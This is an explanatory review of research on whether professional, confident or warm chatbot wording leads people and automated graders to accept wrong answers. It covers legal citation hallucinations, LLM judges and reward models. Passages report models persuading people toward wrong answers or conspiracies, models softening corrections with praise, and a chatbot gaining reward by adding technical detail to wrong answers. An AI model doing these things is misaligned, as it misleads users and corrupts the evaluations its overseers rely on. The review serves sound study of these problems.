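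Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It had 87 entries in May 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Robert also reports that new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models.

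Calculating an error rate from these numbers would also require a denominator, such as the number of court filings that people wrote with AI, which nobody knows. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 such documents in one quarter and 4% contain an invented citation. Judges notice 25% of those 400 filings, which adds 100 cases to the database. In the same quarter a year later, lawyers file 20,000, 3% contain an invented citation, and judges again notice 25% of them. The database gains 150 cases, 50% more than the year before, although the error rate has fallen.

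Use of AI in law is growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing while the number of cases falls, the error rate has probably fallen too, unless courts have become worse at noticing errors or the latest cases have not yet reached the database.

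The database's count also depends on its inclusion rules. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. The database therefore omits filings that nobody challenged, and it also lacks most decisions that never reach a searchable database. One entry can cover many errors. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Other trackers use different rules. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts both suspected and confirmed cases in a UK total of 100.

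Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Social Science Space also suggests that an earlier total of 719 was a tiny fraction of American litigation. But the missing denominator weakens this argument too. A small number of detected cases could mean that the error rate is low, or that it is higher and courts miss most of the errors.

The database can't show whether style is a warning sign of errors, because it contains only inaccurate filings. Even if nearly all of them use formal legal prose, nearly all accurate filings may too. According to Hicks, most of the cases involve people representing themselves, so formal legal prose isn't good evidence that a lawyer wrote the filing.

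A false citation does not prove that the conclusion is wrong. Charlotin told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations "because they were right on the merits".

Invented cases are only part of the problem. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in the database (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which one side's lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking the citations. The corrected version removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. It was more conventional as legal writing because it no longer misquoted anyone, but it still misstated the law.

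### Academic references

Measured error rates are harder to find for academic references than for legal ones, and the figures here are second-hand. According to *your ai is lying to you and getting worse at hiding it*, in the newsletter Good Leadership, a JMIR study from November 2025 found that GPT-4o invented 20% of its academic citations and made errors in 45% of the real ones. By those figures, only 44 of every 100 references would be both real and free of errors, though an error may be minor, such as a wrong page number. The newsletter also reports a 2024 study in which GPT-4 invented 28.6% of its references for systematic reviews, which are papers that gather all the research on a question.

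Both figures come from models that are now old. A chatbot that searches for papers before citing them should invent fewer, although it can still misdescribe what it finds, as the legal research tools did.

GPT-4o invented about one in five academic references in the 2025 study, but only about one in eighty legal citations at its best in Liu and colleagues' test. The requests, the definitions and possibly the versions of the model differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But both kinds of text are professional prose full of citations, and a reader couldn't tell from that alone which error rate to expect.

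An invented reference can look perfect because each of its standard parts (authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages) can be plausible even though nobody wrote the paper. Suppose a model supports the true claim that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy by citing a paper that doesn't exist. The reference could still name a researcher who really studies vitamin C and a real journal, with volume and page numbers that fit the year.

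Academic references can also fail in the other ways that Liu and colleagues list for law. A search will usually show that a paper doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real paper to find out whether it supports a claim. For example, *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper about legal hallucinations, cites Magesh and colleagues for "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses". The audit and its numbers are real, but the numbers cover every false or misgrounded answer, including many that cite genuine cases. The sentence with the mistake reads like any other in a literature review. People made mistakes like this long before language models, and nothing indicates that a model made this one.

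*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) concludes that a legal claim's reliability depends on whether the cited source supports it, not on whether it sounds plausible or the citation is real. The same is true in academic writing. Unsupported claims also appear in business writing. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, covers a report by the consulting firm KPMG that turned out to be full of AI hallucinations.

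As Good Leadership describes them, the two studies of academic references measured how often references were false and did not compare registers. They therefore can't show that an academic style causes false references, though it plausibly could. Academic and legal readers expect citations, so a request for a scholarly answer may lead a model to invent them. If an experiment found more fabricated references in scholarly answers, the reason might be only that those answers cited more sources. Researchers could control for this by asking for the same number of sources in both registers and checking each one.

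## Does professional wording make people trust wrong answers?

Wrong answers mostly read like right ones, so people often accept them. It is unclear whether professional wording is the reason, and two experiments from before chatbots gave conflicting results. In the "Dr. Fox" experiment, which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published in 1973, an actor posing as an expert gave a lively lecture on game theory, full of contradictions and invented words. His audience of educators and mental health professionals mostly rated it favourably, but he also had a false title, a warm delivery and plenty of jokes, so his vocabulary may have had little effect. In 2006, however, Oppenheimer found that needlessly long words made readers think an author was less intelligent, apparently because the text became harder to read.

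### Higher trust and poorer judgement

Overtrust means relying on an answer more than its accuracy warrants, so an increase in trust isn't always overtrust. Suppose readers accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones with plain wording, and 90% and 50% with professional wording. The professional wording makes them accept more wrong answers, but they are no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap between the two acceptance rates is 40 points in both cases.

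Whether the extra trust does harm depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 95% of the time, readers make the correct choice (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one) for 79% of the plain answers and 88% of the professional ones. If it is right 30% of the time, the figures are 66% and 62%. An experiment that shows people only wrong answers can't distinguish a general rise in trust from a loss of judgement. To do that, researchers have to vary style and accuracy separately.

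Researchers also have to decide which aspect of style to vary. "Scurvy is attributable to a deficiency of cholecalciferol" is wrong and formal. Adding "undoubtedly" would make it more confident, and opening with "Great question!" would make it friendlier. Fluency, or how easily a text reads, is another aspect, and long technical words tend to reduce it. A doctor's letter can be formal but also hedged, unfriendly and hard to read.

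Discussions of chatbots often don't distinguish between fluency, authority and formality. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) names fluency and coherence as the main shortcuts people use when deciding whether to trust a chatbot, while *New sources of inaccuracy* suggests that an authoritative style "may invite trust or shallow processing". Both ideas are plausible, but a fluent answer isn't necessarily authoritative, and neither work tests the effect of formality.

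### Confident wording and missed errors

The cleanest test of a single aspect of style concerns confidence. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a moral scenario in a picture and a short text. They also showed them a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, with an explanation. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail.

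The researchers then changed only the words that express certainty. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" and "without doubt". The researchers asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

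| Tone | Reported an error (%) | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4 | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0 | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5 | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the explanation sounded confident. The rates in the table fit the paper's other figures only if they include the explanations without errors, in which 15.5% of participants reported an error anyway. The paper describes the rates as averages over the three kinds of error, but participants caught 39% of the omissions, 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, which average 58%, more than any rate in the table.

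Some of the fall could therefore be in false alarms, since a confident tone might make people less willing to object to anything, whether or not it is wrong. But the effect was largest for omissions, which are real errors, so the confident wording probably made people miss some of them.

Park and colleagues emphasise that confident wording reduced scrutiny while leaving trust and agreement unchanged. Their experiment was too small to establish that trust and agreement did not change. Among people who saw a flawed explanation, those who noticed the error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, and those who missed it gave 3.12. Even if noticing the error caused the whole difference, a 10-percentage-point fall in detection would raise average trust by only about 0.11. Average trust was 0.14 higher for the confident version than for the hedged one, and the 95% confidence intervals extend almost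 0.2 on either side of each average. The same calculation for agreement predicts a rise of 0.08, which matches the observed rise. The data are compatible with confident wording raising trust by as much as one would expect from the fall in error detection.

Participants in this experiment missed about 60% of the omissions, which were steps left out of an argument. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, they missed it and also reported high trust or agreement, compared with 13% to 14.5% for the other errors. This matters because Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that asking for a professional tone can cause omissions. However, readers might be better or worse at noticing other kinds of omission, such as an answer about a drug that doesn't mention its side effects.

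The result doesn't transfer directly to professional prose, because readers can't check moral verdicts against known correct answers and professional writing isn't always confident. If confident wording hides errors, the hedges in academic writing might even make readers more alert to them.

### Right and wrong medical advice

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) varied accuracy, confidence and disclaimers in medical advice. They showed 15 short chatbot replies to 115 people, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland. The replies covered five health problems, including chest pain, heartburn and a child's fever. The researchers judged ten replies accurate and five inaccurate, but no clinician checked their judgement.

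Inaccuracy lowered trust by 2 points on a seven-point scale. Age, gender, health literacy and experience with chatbots made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that accuracy is the main influence on trust and that tone has little effect. Averaging their published scores for the individual replies gives a more complicated picture:

| Advice | Tone | Replies | Thought it accurate (%) | Sounded confident (1–7) | Would follow it (1–7) |
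|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Confident | 5 | 74 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Right | Tentative | 5 | 76 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Wrong | Confident | 3 | 17 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Wrong | Tentative | 2 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Tone made almost no difference to people's willingness to follow correct advice. When the advice was wrong, people were more willing to follow the tentative replies, by about 1.1 points. The content of the replies probably explains this. One confident reply told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", which many people would know to be false. One tentative reply attributed a headache with visual disturbance to "probably just eye strain or dehydration", which is much easier to believe. With only five wrong replies, about different illnesses, we cannot separate the effect of tone from that of plausibility.

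The confidence column shows that participants rated right replies as sounding about 1.3 points more confident than wrong ones, whichever tone the replies were supposed to have. Denecke and Gabarron report that people saw the chatbot as confident regardless of phrasing, but the wrong replies scored only about 4, the midpoint of the scale. People may have judged the style partly by whether they believed the advice. If so, when a survey asks people how professional an answer sounds and finds that they trust professional-sounding answers more, the trust could be causing the higher professionalism ratings.

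Disclaimers were not a dependable safeguard either. Across the seven replies that included a disclaimer, the share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89%. Most participants would also have sought one after most of the replies without a disclaimer. The 89% was for the advice to ignore heartburn, and may reflect the advice more than the disclaimer. The disclaimers' wording also varied, and everyone saw the replies in the same order, so participants could have become more suspicious as they went along.

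The accuracy result is still encouraging, because on average only 23% of participants thought a wrong reply was accurate, compared with 75% for a right one. But the questions were about common health complaints, which people already know something about. The same readers would probably do worse with a question about an unfamiliar drug.

### Friendly and conversational answers

In several experiments, a friendly or conversational manner increased belief in wrong answers. Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people found the more conversational version more credible, even when it claimed ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

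Every answer in that experiment was false. A conversational manner might have made true answers more credible by the same amount, which would have increased trust without making people worse at telling true answers from false ones. Sundar also suggests that a conversational answer persuades because it seems tailored to the person's question, and a formal answer can be tailored too.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to check the information. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose to click one, and the rest had none of these. Trust fell only among those who clicked. The evidence is weaker for the optional button than for the compulsory one, because people who choose to check an answer are probably more sceptical to begin with.

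Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied friendliness and accuracy separately. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, with help from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Each chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

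When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more than with the neutral one. This is better evidence of overtrust than Liao and Sundar's experiment, since warmth is no reason to agree with a wrong answer and participants were free to look up the right one. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none, depending largely on how much they already trusted chatbots. They were also paid £0.10 per question, which gave them little reason to spend time checking.

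People don't always trust language models less after encountering their errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants reported that hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a minor decrease, and 31% reported a significant one. Unchanged trust may be sensible in someone who already expected mistakes. One participant said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, particularly in subjects they knew nothing about.

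Politeness may affect trust differently from warmth. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people take a difficult quiz and concluded that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its errors (*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*). This needn't conflict with the results on warmth, because a polite answer can be formal and a warm one usually isn't.

A professional register usually removes chattiness and warmth. Experiments on these two qualities suggest that making a chatbot's answers professional rather than friendly might make people less likely to believe its mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm also made them less accurate, so a friendly chatbot could mislead people both by making more errors and by making those errors easier to believe.

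### Conviction and apparent evidence

Confidence may matter more in a conversation, where the model can respond to doubts. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for succeeding tried to talk them into a particular answer. Each question had two options, and the persuader argued for the right one about half of the time.

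| Persuader | Followed to the right answer (%) | Followed to the wrong answer (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6 | 45.7 | 42.9 |
| Paid human | 85.1 | 35.4 | 49.7 |

Claude was slightly better than human persuaders at steering quiz takers to right answers and much better at steering them to wrong ones. The gap between how often quiz takers followed good and bad advice was about 7 points smaller with Claude, so they were worse at telling its good advice from its bad advice. Some of the 45.7% would have picked the wrong option without any help, so that figure doesn't measure how many people Claude deceived. The 10-point difference between Claude and human persuaders on wrong answers is more informative.

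An analysis of the messages suggests that Claude succeeded because it expressed more conviction. That is a reasonable guess, but the researchers didn't control how much conviction each persuader expressed, and a model's messages differ from a person's in many other ways. Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz, as people discovered that its advice was sometimes wrong.

People may trust a wrong answer because of its content rather than its wording. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported greater trust in AI than those who heard the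 case against it.

These experiments didn't vary style. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that models persuade by supplying a lot of relevant evidence, and they found that telling a model to give only accurate information made its arguments for a conspiracy far less effective. This suggests that much of the persuasion came from the false claims. A professional answer often contains more figures, named conditions and citations than a casual one, and readers might trust it for those apparent facts rather than its vocabulary. Comparing answers written in the same register but with different amounts of this detail would help separate the two effects.

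### When the user is the one who is wrong

Hedging can also leave a user's false belief in place. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.5, respond when a request for help contains a false statement. Some requests came from a student who wanted study resources for an exam, and others from a professor who wanted academic papers.

The models disagreed in 65.3% of their responses to these requests, but often indirectly. One called a false claim "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Almost three in ten responses mixed disagreement with praise or confirmation, and most of the models tended to put the agreeable part first. The models also seemed less likely to tell a professor outright that a statement was false than to tell a student.

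In an experiment with 300 people, the researchers found that such ambiguous corrections may fail to change a false belief. The wording resembles the way scholars often soften their disagreements. A colleague knows that "an oversimplification" can be a polite way to say "wrong", but someone outside the field may take it to mean "roughly right".

Hedges therefore seem to help when the model is wrong. In the moral scenarios, people reported more errors in a model's reasoning when it was hedged than when it was confident. But when the model is right and the user is wrong, hedges can hide the correction.

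### Readers of medical, legal and scientific answers

Studies of particular professions show that people trust wrong or unverified AI answers, although the studies mostly compare one kind of author with another. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice Despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers to health questions, some from doctors and some from a language model, without identifying the author. Participants rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

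Doctors' professional writing gave their answers no clear advantage over inaccurate answers from a model. This shows that readers struggled to judge accuracy. But the two sets of answers could also differ in length, completeness and friendliness, so the comparison doesn't show which features of the model's answers readers found convincing.

The legal evidence is more relevant to register. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 288 people. When participants didn't know who had written the legal advice, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on a lawyer's. They could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance.

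ChatGPT's advice used more complex language than the lawyers' advice and was shorter. The complex wording may have made it more convincing, which would contradict what Oppenheimer found for essays and other texts, but the two sets of advice also differed in many other ways. The experiments also didn't compare correct advice with incorrect advice. Rewriting the lawyers' advice in more complex language, without changing its content, would show whether the wording mattered.

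There is better evidence for an effect of length than for an effect of professional wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations so that the expressed certainty matched the probability computed by the model, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording can therefore improve readers' judgement if it reflects how likely an answer is to be right.

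Prompts that ask for professional prose can make answers longer or shorter, which makes their effect on trust harder to predict. The detailed expert roles that Xiao and colleagues tested made answers longer, while the professional-tone instruction that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested made them shorter. If readers trust long answers more, the two kinds of prompt could have opposite effects on trust.

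In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*, Maus, Kieser and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to give feedback on solutions by participants in the German Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students. The students rated the feedback as useful and highly correct, but 20% of it contained errors, which the students often failed to notice.

Those high ratings were partly deserved, since a student who assumed that all the feedback was correct would have been right four times out of five. The errors that students missed are better evidence of overtrust than the ratings, and these students had a strong interest in physics. They were also using the system for problems they hadn't yet mastered, which is when errors are hardest to see. All the feedback came from the same system in much the same style, so the study can't show whether plainer comments would have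 made the errors more obvious.

A Purdue University study of 517 programming questions found misinformation in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reports that people trusted the answers anyway because they were polite and well-spoken. In the study, however, the programmers who took part preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human one only 35% of the time and overlooked its misinformation 39% of the time. They attributed their preference to its comprehensive content as well as its articulate style, though people can be wrong about why they prefer something.

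*Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) measures formality itself. American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change, then rated the credibility of its replies. Wang scored the replies for formality, authority cues, positive tone and semantic richness, among other features.

The participants' own characteristics mattered most. People who accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger found the replies more credible. After accounting for these characteristics, Wang found that positive tone and semantic richness were associated with higher credibility. Authority cues were associated with slightly less extreme attitudes to climate change. The paper's summary of its findings doesn't list formality among the features linked to credibility, but formality may still have an effect. These findings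 are correlations, and ChatGPT may have written differently for people who asked different questions.

### How far researchers have isolated professional wording

None of these experiments isolates professional wording as a cause of misplaced trust. To do that, researchers would have to show people right and wrong answers in professional and plain versions that match in claims, length, certainty and warmth. Park and colleagues did something similar for certainty and Yazan and colleagues for warmth. For formality, the nearest evidence is Wang's correlations and the difference in complexity between ChatGPT and the lawyers.

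The indirect evidence doesn't show whether professional wording makes people trust wrong answers more or less. A professional answer is usually less chatty than an ordinary one, and an academic answer is often more hedged. Judging by the experiments on conversation and confidence, both features should make readers a little more sceptical. Needlessly long words can also lower a reader's opinion of the author. But people were more willing to act on the legal advice with the more complex language, and technical terms might make a claim so hard to understand that a reader misses a mistake in it.

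These effects could cancel out on average and still matter for particular readers. A nurse who reads that scurvy comes from a deficiency of cholecalciferol will probably notice the error. Someone who has never seen the word can't, but might well question the claim if it said "vitamin D" instead. For that reader, the professional wording would cause overtrust by making the claim harder to check, even if it didn't make the chatbot seem more expert.

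It is well established that people accept many wrong answers from chatbots, and there is reasonable evidence that the answers' confidence, warmth and length contribute. The popular explanation that professional wording makes people believe wrong answers is plausible but untested.

### Rules on implying a professional licence

California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses a narrower concern, that a chatbot might appear to hold a professional licence. State law already prohibited unlicensed people from using titles and letters, such as "M.D.", that imply a licence to practise a health profession. AB 489 extends those prohibitions to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It also bars terms and phrases, in a system's advertising or in the way it functions, that imply a licensed person is providing its care or advice. The state's health licensing boards can enforce the law,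 and each prohibited use counts as a separate violation. The law covers only health care, so it would not apply to a chatbot presented as a lawyer. Because it restricts only wording that implies a licence, a chatbot that clearly identifies itself as an AI can presumably still use a professional register, such as writing "tumefaction" for "swelling".

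## Do human and automatic graders reward professional style over correctness?

Graders can make the same mistakes as other readers, but their mistakes also affect reported accuracy and model training. When crowdworkers, doctors or an LLM grade a model's answers, researchers usually report the grades as accuracy, so any bias towards professional prose distorts the results. Developers also collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. If raters overlook errors in answers written in a certain style, the chatbot learns to write in that style whether or not its answers become more accurate.

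Graders favour some features that often accompany professional prose, such as confidence and neat formatting. There is much less evidence that they favour the professional register itself.

### Confident errors and technical language

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers looked for errors in model outputs, such as summaries and how-to guides, while another group gave the same outputs an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

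The researchers then varied the style by giving the model instructions that the crowdworkers couldn't see, such as to be authoritative and persuasive or to be cautious and uncertain. The researchers also checked a subset of outputs themselves to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers missed. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors in general, and missed more when the output was assertive.

Another instruction, close to a request for a professional register, asked for "complex language, long words and technical terms, as if you are an expert". Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex outputs as in simple ones, while the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. Technical language didn't seem to hide errors the way assertiveness did. But the researchers could also see the style, so they may have missed some errors if technical terms make them harder to find.

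Overall quality scores still correlated with complexity (0.53) and more strongly with assertiveness (0.68). Assertiveness may raise the scores, or people may call an answer assertive because they already think it is good. General impressions did affect the error counts. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in an output when Hosking and colleagues showed it next to the wrong request, although the mismatch didn't make its statements less true.

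Early evidence also suggests that training on preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not be the reason.

### Early tests of LLM judges

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked LLM judges to rate answers on five criteria and give an overall score. Across the models they compared, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the style score and 0.881 with the correctness score. A judge that formed an overall impression first and then chose a style rating to match would produce the same correlation, so this result doesn't prove that style determined the overall score.

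In their other, more direct experiment, they altered one model's answers and measured how much of its score it lost. It lost 13% when they changed an important fact in every answer, 63% when they compressed the answers, and 96% when they made them sarcastic. The comparison is a little unfair to the judge, because sarcasm affects a whole answer and the planted error affects one statement, but most people with a medical question would still prefer a rude, correct answer to a polite one with an important error.

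Other tests added false signs of authority. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced CALM, a set of bias tests that includes attaching invented books, websites and quotations to an answer. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues found that fake references and rich formatting sway both people and LLM judges. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured text more when its author was labelled an "Expert" than when the label was "Human".

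### Newer judges

Some of these biases have since weakened or reversed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeated CALM's tests on seven LLM judges, five of them from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It also tested eight decision models, the kind that Demir tested on court opinions. The 2026 LLM judges penalised padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded.

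Invented citations now tend to count against an answer. The median decision model picked the better of two answers 66% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation and fell to 41% when the better one did. The 2026 LLM judges were also less likely to pick the better answer when it had such citations. Penalizing these citations may be good judgement, since the sources don't exist and some look implausible. A test with real citations would show whether the judges penalize citations in general.

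Emotional language had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 LLM judges showed the same bias. A preference for unemotional prose would favour most professional writing. However, both answers in each pair reached the correct result and differed only in clarity, so the test doesn't show that judges would choose a wrong professional answer over a correct emotional one. The emotional rewrites may also have been less clear.

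In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing professional style. They took pairs of answers that people had ranked and had a Gemini model add a feature, such as confident wording, to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. For three such features, the table shows the percentage of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the change.

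| Judge | Attractive formatting | Assertive wording | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.1 | 35.3 | 45.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Prometheus 7B (trained as a judge) | 53.2 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B (reward model) | 20.4 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base RM (reward model) | 38.4 | 20.6 | 38.2 |

"Technical detail" here means specific figures and complex terminology, so it is the column closest to a professional register. It rarely misled the two stronger general models, both from 2025, but often misled the weaker of the two reward models. A chatbot trained with that reward model could score higher by adding technical detail to wrong answers.

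The percentages overstate the effect on accuracy because they exclude verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Across all twelve bias tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 of its 4,504 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost about 22 points. But the test may have been too easy, because the researchers kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the better answer. This removed any pair whose new style had misled Gemini.

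Formatting is a more persistent problem than technical wording. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five automatic judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, which adds headings, bold text and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. This isn't a preference for professional register, since a legal memo or a clinical letter can be entirely in paragraphs. But the two preferences could easily be confused if an instruction to sound professional also makes a model add headings.

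### Medical and legal answers

LLM judges often give medical answers higher marks than people do. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a test of medical questions in Bangla, an LLM judge gave GPT-5-Mini 80.2% and human assessors gave it 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 82.5% from the judge and 65.7% from people. The paper suggests that the judge rewarded fluent and confident wording, but it didn't test this by varying the wording. The judge may also have given high marks because it lacked the medical knowledge to notice errors.

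Planting known errors is a better way to test whether judges notice them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) used this method and found that MedGemma 27B, which has extra medical training, did worse than the general model Gemma 3 27B, particularly on wrong doses. If 1% of cases contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. These results show how well the judges detected errors, but not whether professional style affected detection, since the judges might have missed the same errors in plain English.

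Some evidence suggests that style matters too. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) cites a study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which clinical LLM judges tended to favour AI answers over human ones, partly because of length and writing style. A judge's agreement with doctors also depends on what it is rating. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians in which the best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. A judge that agrees with doctors about clarity may therefore disagree with them about safety, as may have happened in Abdullahi and colleagues' experiment on medical roles.

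In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write a judgment for the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. The official examiners marked the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Total from examiners (of 100) | Total from GPT-4o | Language marks from examiners (of 10) | Language marks from GPT-4o |
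|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 11B | 8 | 85 | 3 | 8 |

The examiners gave all three judgments 0 for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each 28. The examiners said GPT-4.1's judgment looked like a real ruling until they read it carefully. Karp and colleagues conclude that the automatic grader overvalued style.

Bielik's result doesn't fit that explanation well. The examiners found that the judgment it wrote used no legal terminology and was too terse to understand, yet GPT-4o gave it 85. GPT-4o seems to have scored all the judgments generously, whether or not they read like legal texts. The experiment also had only three judgments and one automatic grader, and the examiners knew that models had written the judgments.

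Human graders may reward legal style as well. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, cites research in which law exam answers tended to get higher grades when they were longer and used more legal jargon. This correlation doesn't show that style raised the grades, since students who know more law probably also know more of its vocabulary.

### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

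Some chatbot rankings use votes instead of marks. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed systems and vote for the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into a ranking. It gives every system a strength, *s*, and assumes that the log odds of X beating Y equal *s*(X) − *s*(Y).

LMSYS (2024), which ran the leaderboard, added style to this calculation. For each vote, it included the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The model estimates a weight for each difference at the same time as it estimates the systems' strengths. With length as the only style variable, the equation is:

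log odds that X beats Y = *s*(X) − *s*(Y) + *w* × *z*

In a simplified version, *z* is 1 if X's answer is longer and −1 if Y's is longer, and *w* is the weight of length. Suppose 1,000 people vote as follows:

| | X wins | Y wins | Odds of X winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's answer is longer | 480 | 360 | 4 to 3 |
| Y's answer is longer | 40 | 120 | 1 to 3 |
| All votes | 520 | 480 | 13 to 12 |

X wins 52% of all votes, so it ranks first without an adjustment. But its odds of winning are four times as high when its answer is the longer one. In the model, being longer therefore doubles an answer's odds and being shorter halves them (*w* = log 2, or 0.69). Undoing the doubling in the first row changes X's odds from 4:3 to 2:3, and undoing the halving in the second row also gives 2:3. At equal length, X would therefore win 40% of votes, so Y ranks first after the adjustment. The difference in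 strength, *s*(X) − *s*(Y), is log(2/3), or −0.41.

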